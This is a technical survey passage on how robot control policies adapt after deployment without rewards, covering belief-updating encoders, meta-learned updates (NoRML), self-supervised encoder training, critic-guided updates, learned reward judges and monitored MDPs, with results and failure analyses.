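A later experiment consisted of 120 trials with a real Franka arm and a long box with a heavy object hidden at the left, middle or right. SCOUT needed 2.2 attempts on average to pick up the box and 2.9 to push it, compared with 3.3 and 5.6 for the policy without adaptation. The real trials did not include the history encoder, so the evidence that correcting a belief works better than reading the history in one pass comes only from simulation.

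### How adaptation fails and what the logs show

The estimate can be wrong when conditions fall outside the training range or in a gap within it. Li and colleagues divided the range of each hidden property into five segments and trained SCOUT on the first, third and fifth. SCOUT needed 2.25 attempts to lift the bar on those segments and 4.56 on the other two, not much better than the 4.96 of a policy that never adapts. On a task with a sliding brick, it did almost as well on the untrained segments as on the trained ones. CaDM's half-cheetah return fell from 8,264 within the training range to 4,662 far outside it.

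If a system has a forward model, this failure appears in its logs as a prediction error that stays above the level seen in simulation after adaptation has had time to work. RMA has no forward model, and the robot has no true $z$ to compare with its estimate $\hat z$. That estimate may take values that never occurred in simulation, but it may also look normal, because a network can map an unfamiliar history to a familiar output. The robot's motion gives further clues. Aljalbout and colleagues list overshooting or undershooting as a symptom of wrong physical parameters, slipping as a symptom of poorly modelled contact, and slow drift or new vibrations as symptoms of worn parts.

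A history can also contain too little information to distinguish the conditions. *Physical AI* notes that a picture of an object can show its shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. Similarly, if a slow gait never pushes sideways hard enough to slip on either dry rubber or damp tile, the joints move the same way on both. An estimator that minimises squared error then outputs the average of the two correct vectors, so the logged $\hat z$ is the same on every floor until it jumps at the first slip. A short window can also drop the useful part of the history. If a robot with RMA stops on ice for a second, the last half second contains only standing, so $\hat z$ may return to its usual value and the robot may slip again on its next step. A recurrent policy could retain information about the ice for longer.

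The designer can check for this problem in simulation, where the true $z$ is available. If the estimator's mean squared error for one component of $z$ is about as large as that component's variance, the history contains almost no information about that component.

SCOUT's belief $q$ can also stay at its starting value because the encoder $E$ has learned to give every outcome the same code, which the forward model then predicts with zero error. Li and colleagues saw this collapse on the doors, where many training examples show a partly open door and the policy doesn't need the belief. They prevented it by also training the encoder so that a second network could reconstruct the observed motion from the code. Without this, success fell from 97% to 73%. Since zero prediction error can look like success, the operator should also log the spread of the codes.

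Another failure occurs when the teacher relies on facts that no sensor reveals. Suppose the block from the earlier example needs a push of 4 newtons on the slippery table and 10 on the rough one. The teacher is given the friction and always succeeds. A student that cannot tell the tables apart and minimises squared error learns to push with 7 newtons, which may fail on both. In simulation, the student's imitation error levels off well above zero, and its return stays far below the teacher's. On the robot, it makes the same intermediate movement everywhere. Comparing RMA with its expert helps check for this problem. The expert led by only 2.7 percentage points, so the half-second history contained most of what the policy needed. Kumar and colleagues also rounded the terrain height to one decimal place to keep the policy from depending on details the robot would struggle to estimate.

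Even when some movement would reveal the friction, the policy may never make it. The teacher in the example has no reason to nudge the block, so the student has no nudge to copy. RMA has the same weakness, because its policy learns to walk with the true $z$ and the second phase trains only the estimator. RMA works when ordinary walking happens to reveal enough about $z$. A recurrent policy trained on its own return can learn to nudge the block, because nudging raises that return in simulation.

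A missing test movement and an uninformative history look much alike in the logs, because in both cases the estimate stays flat until something goes wrong. The designer can tell them apart in simulation by adding a short scripted movement, such as a quick sideways shuffle, and retraining the estimator on histories that include it. If the estimate then follows the true friction, the robot can make the same movement at the start of each run.

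## Updating the policy's weights without rewards

A policy with fixed weights can adapt only in ways it learned in simulation. If real conditions fall outside the simulator family, the robot may have to change the weights. Without rewards, it cannot compute the advantage $A$ that an ordinary policy-gradient step needs, so something else has to determine the direction of the update.

### NoRML: learning the update in simulation

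Yang and colleagues' method, NoRML, trains a second neural network to set that direction. It extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights $\theta$ from which a single gradient step produces good weights for a new environment. This step is the ordinary policy-gradient update. For each recorded action, it moves the weights in proportion to $A$ along $d_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the action more likely.

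MAML computes $A$ from rewards collected in the new environment, so it needs them in deployment too. NoRML replaces $A$ with a small network $A_\psi$ that takes the state, the action and the next state, and it adds a learned offset $\theta_{\text{off}}$. With a step size $\alpha$, the adapted weights for environment $i$ are

$$\theta_i=\theta+\theta_{\text{off}}+\alpha\sum_t A_\psi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,d_t.$$

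Yang and colleagues' simplest test shows why $A_\psi$ needs the next state as an input. An agent on a plane has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but an unknown angle rotates every movement. If the angle is 90 degrees anticlockwise, the action "right" moves the agent up and the action "down" moves it right. The agent first tries many directions. When "down" moves it right, $A_\psi$ can give that transition a high value, and the update makes "down" more likely. Without rotation, "down" moves the agent below the start and should get a low value. A function of the state and action alone would give "down" the same value in both cases.

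Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw ten environments from the simulator family. In each, run the current policy for 25 episodes and record the transitions without rewards.
2. Compute the adapted weights $\theta_i$ for each environment.
3. Run each adapted policy for another 25 episodes in its environment, with rewards, and adjust $\theta$, $\theta_{\text{off}}$ and $\psi$ together so that the adapted policies earn more.

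In deployment, the robot carries out only the recording and the single update, so it needs no rewards.

The third step, the outer loop, is what makes the update useful. If $J_i$ is the return in environment $i$, the chain rule gives the effect of the value that $A_\psi$ assigns to transition $t$:

$$\frac{\partial J_i(\theta_i)}{\partial A_\psi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}=\alpha\,d_t\cdot\nabla J_i(\theta_i).$$

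The dot product is positive when making that action more likely would also raise the adapted policy's return. Training raises $A_\psi$ for that transition when the dot product is positive and lowers it when the dot product is negative. The output of $A_\psi$ need not resemble the true advantage, as long as the resulting update improves the adapted policy's return.

The offset is the same for every environment, so it carries no information about the robot's current one. It lets the agent behave differently when exploring and when acting. The agent should move in many directions to discover the rotation, but in one direction to reach the goal. Without the offset, a single gradient step must both remove the random movement and choose the direction.

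#### Results

In the point-agent test, the reward at each of ten steps was minus the distance to the goal. The total reward after adaptation rose to about −0.4 with the offset, while neither MAML nor NoRML got above −1 without it. Yang and colleagues then made the reward sparse, giving −1 per step until the agent came within 0.1 of the goal. MAML's performance dropped sharply, but NoRML still learned an $A_\psi$ that peaked for movements straight towards the goal.

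The second test was to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with an angle sensor that was wrong by up to 10 degrees either way. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum score of 500, but NoRML needed less training, even though MAML received rewards during adaptation. NoRML without its offset never reached a high score, and domain randomization failed to solve the task. However, the randomized policy had no memory. A policy with memory might have inferred the sensor's error from the pole's motion, so the test does not show that the weights had to change.

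The third test used a half-cheetah whose two hip motors' connections might be swapped. Yang and colleagues removed the body's position and forward speed from the observations, so the robot could not have computed its distance-based reward. NoRML learned faster than MAML and ended with a higher return. Domain randomization matched NoRML's return but produced a gait that rocked the body more. With one recorded episode instead of 25, NoRML still adapted reasonably well, while MAML needed at least five to do about as well.

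All three tests were simulated, and Yang and colleagues left transfer to a real robot for future work. The update is also useful only for the faults that the outer loop trained on. If two environments differ only in their reward functions, $A_\psi$ receives the same transitions in both, so on average the update is the same.

### One real episode instead of 25

A robot might fall in each of the twenty-five exploratory episodes. Ada and Ugur (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number to one by generating the rest. Their method, UMCNP, keeps NoRML's starting weights, offset and $A_\psi$, and adds a model of the dynamics. They train the model on transitions saved from NoRML's training, without rewards or environment parameters.

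The model, a conditional neural process, turns each recorded transition into a vector with an encoder $g$ and averages the vectors. A decoder $f$ then predicts the mean and spread of the next state for any state $s$ and action $a$:

$$(\mu,\sigma)=f\!\left(s,\;a,\;\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}g(s_j,a_j,s'_j)\right).$$

The average describes the environment regardless of the number or order of the transitions. In deployment, the robot records one episode and computes this average. The model then generates 24 more episodes from the same real initial state by feeding each predicted state back to the exploring policy. NoRML's update uses all 25 episodes.

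| Task | Real data | NoRML | UMCNP | NoRML with 25 real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point agent | 1 episode | −11.5 ± 1.4 | −1.0 ± 0.1 | −1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Cart and pole | 5 transitions | 145 ± 49 | 424 ± 40 | not reported |
| Cart and pole | 50 transitions | 239 ± 56 | 427 ± 43 | not reported |
| Walking robot | 1 episode | 1,609 ± 317 | 1,845 ± 339 | 1,755 ± 371 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The gains on the point agent and the pole are clear, but the intervals for the walking robot overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. NoRML's poor result from one point-agent episode is consistent with its success with one half-cheetah episode, because a point-agent episode has only ten steps and the rotation can take any value, while the half-cheetah had only two wirings to tell apart.

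The generated episodes make the gradient less noisy but add no information about the real environment, which must still be inferred from the one real episode. If the robot has a fault that the simulator family lacks, the model may generate 24 plausible episodes from the wrong environment, and they will outweigh the real one. A large spread $\sigma$ gives a partial warning, because it can indicate an uncertain prediction.

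A designer who can write the reward as a formula can retrain the policy in a corrected simulator while the robot operates. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) uses flight data to correct the simulated dynamics, then improves the policy in a differentiable simulator, which provides the derivatives of the outcome. The policy adapts to unknown disturbances within five seconds of training. In one real tracking task, two updates over ten seconds of flight compensated for a large mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics.

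### Training the encoder on a task the robot can mark itself

Hansen and colleagues call their method policy adaptation during deployment (PAD). They split the policy into an encoder with weights $\theta_e$, which turns camera images into features, and an action head with weights $\theta_a$, which turns features into actions. A third part, with weights $\theta_s$, receives the features of two consecutive images and predicts the action taken between them:

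$$L(\theta_e,\theta_s)=\big\|a_t-h_{\theta_s}\big(f_{\theta_e}(o_t),\,f_{\theta_e}(o_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2 .$$

In simulation, the designer minimises the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus a multiple of $L$, so the encoder serves both tasks. In deployment, the robot minimises only $L$. After every action, it makes 32 randomly cropped copies of its latest observation and takes one gradient step on $\theta_e$ and $\theta_s$. The action head stays frozen. Freezing $\theta_s$ as well made almost no difference.

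Hansen and colleagues predict the action because predicting the next features would allow the collapse that SCOUT's encoder suffered on the doors.

In simulated tasks with randomly changed colours, updating the encoder raised the return on all nine tasks, for example from 406 to 468 for a walking robot. Over episodes ten times as long, that robot's return rose from 3,830 to 5,505. Fine-tuning with real rewards needed ten recorded episodes to beat PAD on this task and 100 on another, and it still trailed on a third. The updates also helped when the physics changed, but some results were much worse with them than without:

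| Test | Prediction task | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm pushes a cube, patterned cloth | Action | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm pushes a cube, disco lights | Action | 72% | 84% |
| Simulated push, arm mounted elsewhere | Action | 86% | 84% |
| Simulated push, object, mount and speed changed | Action | 48% | 76% |
| Maze with new lighting | Action | 239 | −460 |
| Maze with new lighting | Image rotation | −84 | 312 |
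| Original training maze | Action | 585 | −416 |
| Original training maze | Image rotation | 729 | 681 |

The percentages are success rates and the other figures are returns. Each real-world result comes from 25 runs, so the gain on the cloth is six extra successes. In the maze, an agent that acts at random scores about −870. In the rotation task, the network must recognise whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

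The losses with action prediction occurred in every maze, including the training maze. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task's gradients have to correlate with the main task's. The maze also has only a few discrete actions, so predicting them is easier and teaches the encoder less. Another possibility is that the 32 copies all show the same action, so the encoder lowers its prediction error by favouring recent actions whatever the image shows.

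PAD can repair the features, but it cannot change how the frozen head responds to them. Li and colleagues criticise it because, when the physics changes, it adjusts the robot's perception instead of giving the policy an estimate of the new physics. The gain from 48% to 76% shows that adapting the features can still help, but not that the robot has learned, say, to push a heavier cube harder.

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) also freezes the action head, but it trains the encoder to make the distribution of real features match the simulated one. A discriminator network learns to tell the features of real images from stored simulated features, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Matching distributions is not enough by itself, because if the cube is on the left as often as on the right, an encoder that swaps the two sides produces the same distribution but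 sends the arm the wrong way. Networks that predict the robot's motion from the features help rule out this error, because swapped features would move in the wrong direction when the robot acts. Random movements were good enough data for the alignment, but performance did not rise steadily with more updates.

### Using the simulator's critic

Many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy, an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return like the one in Q-learning. Engineers usually discard it before deployment. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, keep it on the robot, freeze it and move the policy towards actions that it rates more highly. Their method, TEMPO, minimises

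$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[Q\big(o_i,\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal H\big(Z(o_i,\pi_\theta(o_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $Z$ is the critic's predicted distribution of returns and $Q$ is its mean. The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how spread out $Z$ is, and favouring high entropy discourages actions for which the critic is overconfident. A memory keeps the 16,000 observations with the lowest predicted values, and each update samples about 2,000 of them, favouring the lowest.

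In simulation, a four-legged Go2 robot scored 25.6 in its training conditions. With an extra 7.5 kg on its body, it scored 12.7 without TEMPO and 17.6 with it, so TEMPO recovered a little over a third of the loss. Most of the policies tested had trained without domain randomization, which made them easier to improve than a typical deployed policy. But TEMPO also helped a policy trained with domain randomization. Combining it with RMA, which adapts without changing its weights, gave further gains in conditions beyond RMA's training ranges.

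The researchers then attached weights to both left calves of a real Go2 and let it adapt for four minutes on its own processor. Its average score for following five speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. The score rose for every command, by between 2 and 15 points, but the researchers ran the adaptation only once, so it is unclear how reliable the gain is.

The critic must use only observations that the robot has. Peng and colleagues' critic, for instance, received the true environment parameters, so it could not run on their robot arm. The frozen critic also still estimates value under the training conditions. Unlike $A_\psi$, it does not receive the next state, so it cannot detect that an action had an unexpected result. If it learned on dry floors that a hard push earns more reward, it may still rate hard pushes highly on ice. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that a badly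 miscalibrated critic may make adaptation worse. The updates may work mainly by improving the policy in states that it seldom visited in training, where it had not yet learned to choose the actions that the critic rates highest.

Learning a new critic on the robot would take far more data. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out learning a critic for adaptation within a single episode and instead uses a reward based on estimated progress. The next section covers this and other substitutes.

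### Weights that change at every step

Hebbian networks change their weights in deployment without a loss function. In the version that Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, put on legged robots, the weight between neurons with activations $o_i$ and $o_j$ changes at every step by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_io_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D).$$

Each connection has its own five coefficients, including the rate $\eta$. An evolutionary search chooses them in simulation to maximise the return, and the robot then applies the resulting rule without rewards. This approach follows *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020), in which a simulated four-legged robot adapted to leg damage not seen in training.

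Leung and colleagues trained policies for a six-legged robot with 18 joints without randomizing the simulator. In simulation, the Hebbian network did about as well as one with fixed weights, and a recurrent network did slightly better. On the real robot, the best Hebbian network walked at about 7 cm/s, while the other two kinds barely moved in 20 seconds. Policies trained with domain randomization would be harder to beat.

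Because the changes keep adding up, the weights can grow without limit. Leung and colleagues prevent this by dividing each layer's weights by the largest one. A walking robot's policy weights then cycle along with its gait. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) shows, on simulated robots, that less frequent updates based on averaged activations can make the weights settle at fixed values instead.

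### Why the loss can fall while the return falls too

In PAD, the prediction error can fall without the robot getting better at its task. For example, before the arm touches a cube, images of the arm alone show which action the robot took, so an encoder can predict every action perfectly while losing track of the cube. Hansen and colleagues count this as an advantage when the ignored object is a distraction.

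*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), a paper on image recognition, gives a condition under which an auxiliary update helps. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the loss that matters and $g_s$ the gradient of the auxiliary loss. If the main loss is smooth, a step of size $\eta$ down the auxiliary loss changes the main loss by at most

$$-\eta\,(g_m\cdot g_s)+\tfrac12\beta\,\eta^2G^2,$$

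where $G$ is an upper limit on the length of $g_s$ and $\beta$ limits how fast the main gradient can change. The main loss is certain to fall when $0<\eta<2(g_m\cdot g_s)/(\beta G^2)$. With $\beta=10$ and $G=1$, a dot product of 0.2 allows steps below 0.04, and a dot product of 0.02 only steps below 0.004. If the dot product is negative, a small enough step makes the main loss worse.

The theorem assumes convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Even so, across 75 sets of corrupted images, the dot product correlated with the reduction in errors at 0.93, or 0.89 when updates accumulated from image to image. Training on a task that didn't suit the images gave no benefit. Learning to recognise rotated images raised accuracy on video frames of ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%, because it is often impossible to tell whether a picture of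 a plane in the sky has been rotated.

A robot needs the return to compute $g_m$, so it cannot compute the dot product in deployment. The designer can compute it in simulators that the policy has not trained on, and can measure the return there before and after the update. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses such a check during training and turns off the auxiliary loss when the gradients' directions differ too much. It warns that the estimate can be noisy and require a lot of computation. Another remedy is to train the networks in a way that reduces conflicts between the two gradients. *CTA* (2025), also on images, does this by training the self-supervised network to match the features of a frozen network that has learned the main task.

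NoRML has the strongest protection against updates that improve a learned score without improving the return, because its outer loop trains the update on the return of the updated policy. Still, a better score from $A_\psi$ or from TEMPO's critic doesn't prove that the return has improved outside the conditions where those networks were trained.

### Step size, frozen parts and resets

The updates that worked on robots were small or changed few weights. TEMPO uses a learning rate of 0.000005 and updates once every 128 control steps. At 50 control steps per second, that is one update about every 2.6 seconds and fewer than a hundred in the four-minute run. PAD updates after every action, but in the maze it used a tenth of its training learning rate. NoRML can take one large step because its outer loop trained the policy that results from that same step in simulation. If a designer changes the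 step's size or repeats it, the resulting policy is no longer the one the outer loop trained.

The parts of a policy that unlabelled data cannot correct should stay frozen. When only the colours change, the right action for a given cube position stays the same, so it makes sense to freeze PAD's action head. When a motor weakens, the right action changes, so a method that updates only the encoder is a poor fit. SCOUT updates only its belief vector, so it can take several update steps per attempt without damaging the policy. On the ambiguous doors, five steps gave 97% success and one step gave 83%.

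A designer can also add a penalty for moving far from the original policy. Alfarra and colleagues tried this on the simulated Go2 with 4 kg on one calf, using their method without the entropy term and the selective memory. The return fell steadily from 16.8 to 15.6 as the penalty grew. Storing a copy of the original weights gives protection without lowering the return, since the robot can restore them at the start of each job or when a known disturbance ends. Such a reset may not always be necessary. In the Go2 simulations, policies that had adapted to heavy loads matched the original again as soon as the load was gone. Resetting matters more over long periods, because TEMPO's memory keeps old observations with scores that may no longer be accurate. The robot also needs physical resets, as NoRML's exploratory episodes all begin from a starting position and someone has to put a fallen robot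 back there.

Fixed weights are safer when conditions change quickly. A robot that updates its weights every 2.6 seconds may fall on ice before its first update, while RMA, with fixed weights, revises its estimate ten times a second. Updating also gains little when the real conditions resemble the simulator's. When Hansen and colleagues tested policies in their unchanged training environments, the policies scored slightly lower with updates than without on all nine simulated control tasks, though the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

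The case for fixed weights is strongest when a single bad action can injure someone. A designer can test a fixed policy for dressing people on thousands of simulated arms, but after the first update the robot runs a policy that nobody has tested. A better approach would be to record data with the fixed policy, update a copy between jobs, and install the copy only if it passes tests in simulation.

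## Replacing the missing reward with a learned or occasional one

The updates in the previous section change a policy without measuring how well it performed. A designer can instead restore the reward, either by training a model to estimate it from sensor data or by having a person or an extra instrument supply the true reward some of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then becomes possible again, but a policy trained on an estimated reward can learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

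### Success detectors and progress models

A success detector is a classifier that takes images or other readings from an attempt and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded. The block-pushing robot, for example, cannot sense where the block stopped, but a camera above the table can record it. The simulator tracks the block's position, so it can render thousands of correctly labeled pictures to train the detector. On the real table, the robot earns 1 point whenever the detector's output is above 0.5. A designer who distrusts rendered images can label real ones by hand.

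A detector can be accurate on average and still make a poor reward. Suppose it passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 90 successes and 45 failures get a reward of 1, so a third of the rewarded attempts are failures. The problem is worse if the failures that pass share a cause, such as the gripper blocking the camera's view of the mark. If the detector always passes those, a policy that always blocks the view averages a reward of 1 per attempt, while one that always succeeds averages 0.9. Training then favours blocking the view, even though the detector was wrong on only 5.5% of the original attempts.

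A detector that scores only the end of an attempt gives little guidance in a long task. A progress model instead estimates after each frame how much of the task the robot has completed. It usually trains on recordings of people doing the task correctly, which contain no examples of failure. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists several ways to supply them. ReWiND plays part of a recording backwards, so that a gripper appears to undo its work, and uses the result as a failed attempt. VLAC uses mismatched examples as negatives, and ROBOMETER adds judgements about which of two whole attempts was better.

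### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model has already seen many kinds of objects and tasks, so it may be able to judge a new task without being trained on it. *TOPReward* (2026) looks at the probabilities such a model gives to its possible next words and uses the probability that the task is complete as the reward. Computing this for longer and longer parts of the video gives a curve of progress. The method rescales the curve within each attempt to show progress, but compares the raw probabilities to decide which attempts succeeded, because rescaling would hide the difference between an attempt that reaches 0.9 and one that never gets past 0.3. The paper's benchmark covers 130 real manipulation tasks on several kinds of robot arm.

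Other projects train the judge on robot data. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on human-checked recordings of real robots. Its own fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. More accurate judges also led to better policies after reinforcement learning, both in simulation and on real robots. This is the best evidence here that testing a judge on recordings is worthwhile. But the accuracy of the leading general-purpose models varied a lot between robots and scenes, and even small reward errors could affect how much the policy improved.

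*SRPO* (2025) tested a progress reward on five real-robot tasks, with 30 successful and 20 failed recordings of each, and found consistently high scores. With only 20 failures per task, though, a reward that marks them all correctly could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong about as many as 14% of such failures. *Large Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of real-robot policies that stopped making particular mistakes after adaptation with a vision-language reward, but examples don't show how often this works.

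A judge also needs information about what the owner wants. If the instruction names the far mark, a vision-language model can check whether the block reached it. If nobody has named a mark, both the model and the robot have to guess.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

Language models can produce a substitute reward without a judge. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, such as a math problem with no supplied solution. The method provisionally treats the most common final answer as correct, gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that reached it and 0 to the others, then updates the model with a policy gradient.

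If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common of 64 attempts. Training then makes it more frequent. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time but the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training reinforces the wrong answer, and the success rate falls towards zero. Over a set of questions, accuracy therefore moves towards the share of questions on which the most common answer was already right. If that share is 70% and a single attempt is right 50% of the time on average, the model can gain 20 percentage points. Any further gain has to come from applying what it learns on one question to another.

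For robots, agreement is weaker evidence. Two different pushes may both move a block to the mark, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean either is wrong. Policies trained in the same simulator also share its errors. If the simulated floor has too much grip, ten policies may all agree on a step that slips on the real floor. To detect the slip, the robot needs a signal about the outcome, which is why *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned in the previous section, uses estimated progress.

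### When a learned reward meets different dynamics

A designer can also infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour in the simulator and use it on the real robot. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the simulator and the real world behave differently.

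Take the wet tile from the discussion of DARC, which a robot crosses with probability 0.8 in simulation and 0.2 in reality. An expert in the simulator chooses between the tile and the detour worth 1 point. That choice depends only on the tile's average reward, so these three reward functions explain the expert's behaviour equally well:

| Reward for crossing | Reward for slipping | Average in simulation | Average in reality |
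|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 0 (true) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |

The real robot should take the detour under the true reward, but under the reward in the second row it steps on the tile, where it usually slips and earns 4 points for slipping. More demonstrations in the simulator cannot correct this, because all three averages are the same there.

The theorem generalises the table. Let $R_1$ be the true reward function, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the transition probabilities in simulation and reality. For any function $L(s,a)$ whatsoever, there is a reward function $R_2$ that has the same average as $R_1$ for every state and action in simulation, and for which

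$$\sum_{s'}\tau_2(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=L(s,a)\quad\text{wherever the two environments differ at }(s,a).$$

For each state and action, the two requirements are two linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a common solution. For the tile, the equations are $0.8x+0.2y=2.4$ and $0.2x+0.8y=L$, which have a solution for any $L$.

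The result covers every source of data that depends on the reward only through the value function $Q$. One is an expert who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage. Another is a critic kept from simulation, like TEMPO's, if a designer tries to infer the reward function from it.

The theorem describes which reward functions are consistent with the data, so a learning algorithm biased toward simple functions may well still find the true one. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on the next state. It does not apply to a success detector trained on labelled outcomes, because a label for slipping determines the reward for slipping, regardless of how often the robot slips.

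Comparisons between short recordings also contain more information than demonstrations. If a person prefers a clip of crossing to a clip of slipping, that preference rules out the second row of the table. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided that people make mistakes in a known pattern, more often when two clips are nearly equal in value. If people never made mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only how the clips rank. Crossing ranks above the detour and the detour above slipping in both the first and third rows, so the ranking does not show how much worse slipping is. If the simulated tile never lets the robot slip, comparisons of simulated clips don't determine the reward for slipping. A designer should therefore label outcomes directly and include some that happen only in reality.

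### Monitored MDPs

Monitored MDPs, which appeared earlier as a contrast to sparse rewards, describe a true reward that the agent can see only some of the time. The environment has its usual states, actions and reward $r^{E}$. The monitor has its own states, actions and reward $r^{M}$, and its next state can depend on what happens in the environment. At each step the agent chooses an action for each of them. It then receives $r^{M}$ and either $r^{E}$ or the blank symbol $\bot$. Its goal is to maximise

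$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(r^{E}_{t}+r^{M}_{t}\big)\Big],$$

which includes the rewards that it never saw. In the corridor with two coins, the monitor is either on or off, the button switches it, and $r^{M}$ is the penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin with the monitor off, but the agent has to pay the penalty at first to learn which coin is larger.

Parisi and colleagues showed that an agent never presses the button if it assumes the best about untried actions. Their remedy separates exploring from maximizing reward. At step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, and calls that number of tries $N$. If $(\log t)/N$ is above a threshold, it goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently believes is best. With a threshold of 1, a combination it has tried twice triggers exploration from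 step 8, and one it has tried ten times only from step 22,027. The agent therefore presses the button often enough to learn, but less and less often over time.

#### Rewards that the agent can never see

A learned or occasional reward can replace the missing one if the agent can see every reward under some conditions. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem solvable if a single policy is optimal under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* is stricter and counts a problem as unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. The definitions differ when the hidden reward could not change the best action, for instance when it is at most 0 and the agent can always earn 1 elsewhere.

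For unsolvable problems, *Model-Based Exploration* sets the cautious goal of finding the best policy under the assumption that every reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value. In its example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe what is on the left, so under this assumption it goes up, even if the chest is there.

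A cautious agent assumes that any hidden reward is the lowest possible one. If every reward is hidden, all actions have the same assumed reward, so every policy has the same assumed return in a task of fixed length. If the lowest reward is negative and the agent can end the episode, the cautious policy is to stop as soon as possible. A designer who wants caution on a real robot therefore needs some known rewards, either from the simulator or from occasional labels.

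The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration*, Monitored MBIE-EB, estimates the average rewards and the transitions from counts, and alternates two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode, it adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as data accumulate, gives the lowest possible value to any environment reward it has never seen, and follows the best policy for the resulting model. This alone would discourage the agent from ever looking for hidden rewards. In an "observe" episode, the agent therefore earns points only for trying actions whose reward it has not yet seen, plus a small bonus for rarely tried ones. After $N$ attempts with no reward shown, the number of points is

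$$1-e^{-\beta/N},$$

which is an upper estimate of the chance that the reward is visible at all. With $\beta=3$, it is 0.26 after 10 failed attempts and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

With suitable settings, the algorithm is almost always within $\epsilon$ of the best cautious policy, except during a number of steps of order

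$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,H}{\epsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{5}\rho},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a working monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. A matching lower bound for a simpler problem shows that some dependence on $1/\rho$ is unavoidable.

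The algorithm beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 small benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. In one task, some cells carried a hidden 10-point penalty. The earlier method kept visiting them because its random initial estimates of their value never changed, while the new one learned to avoid them. When the new algorithm was told in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because starting the older method from pessimistic estimates would also fix its behaviour in the long run. The new algorithm has to count visits to every state, which rules out camera images as input.

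#### Filling in hidden rewards with a network

A neural network can learn the reward from the steps where it is visible and predict it on the others. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward, but loses 0.2 points for each step on which it asks. With the reward network, it soon stopped asking and watered the plants well. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zero kept asking at every step, because it learned that watering earned points only when it asked. A robot that trained only on the steps with visible rewards kept asking whenever it watered.

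In the next test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, but it watered the plants on the right about equally well. This task is formally unsolvable, since the plants on the right might have needed no water. The network succeeded because it relied on the assumption that similar plants have similar rewards. The third test broke this assumption by placing cacti only on the right, where watering one lost the robot a point. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, although they looked different in its input.

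The remedy is to train 500 reward networks from different starting weights, repeatedly draw ten at random, and improve the policy on those of the ten that predict the worst result. In a room with unfamiliar plants on the unmonitored side, the ordinary policy watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. Policies trained this way watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more. The method doesn't determine whether the unfamiliar plant needs water, and if it does, watering it less is a mistake.

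#### Choosing which rewards to pay for

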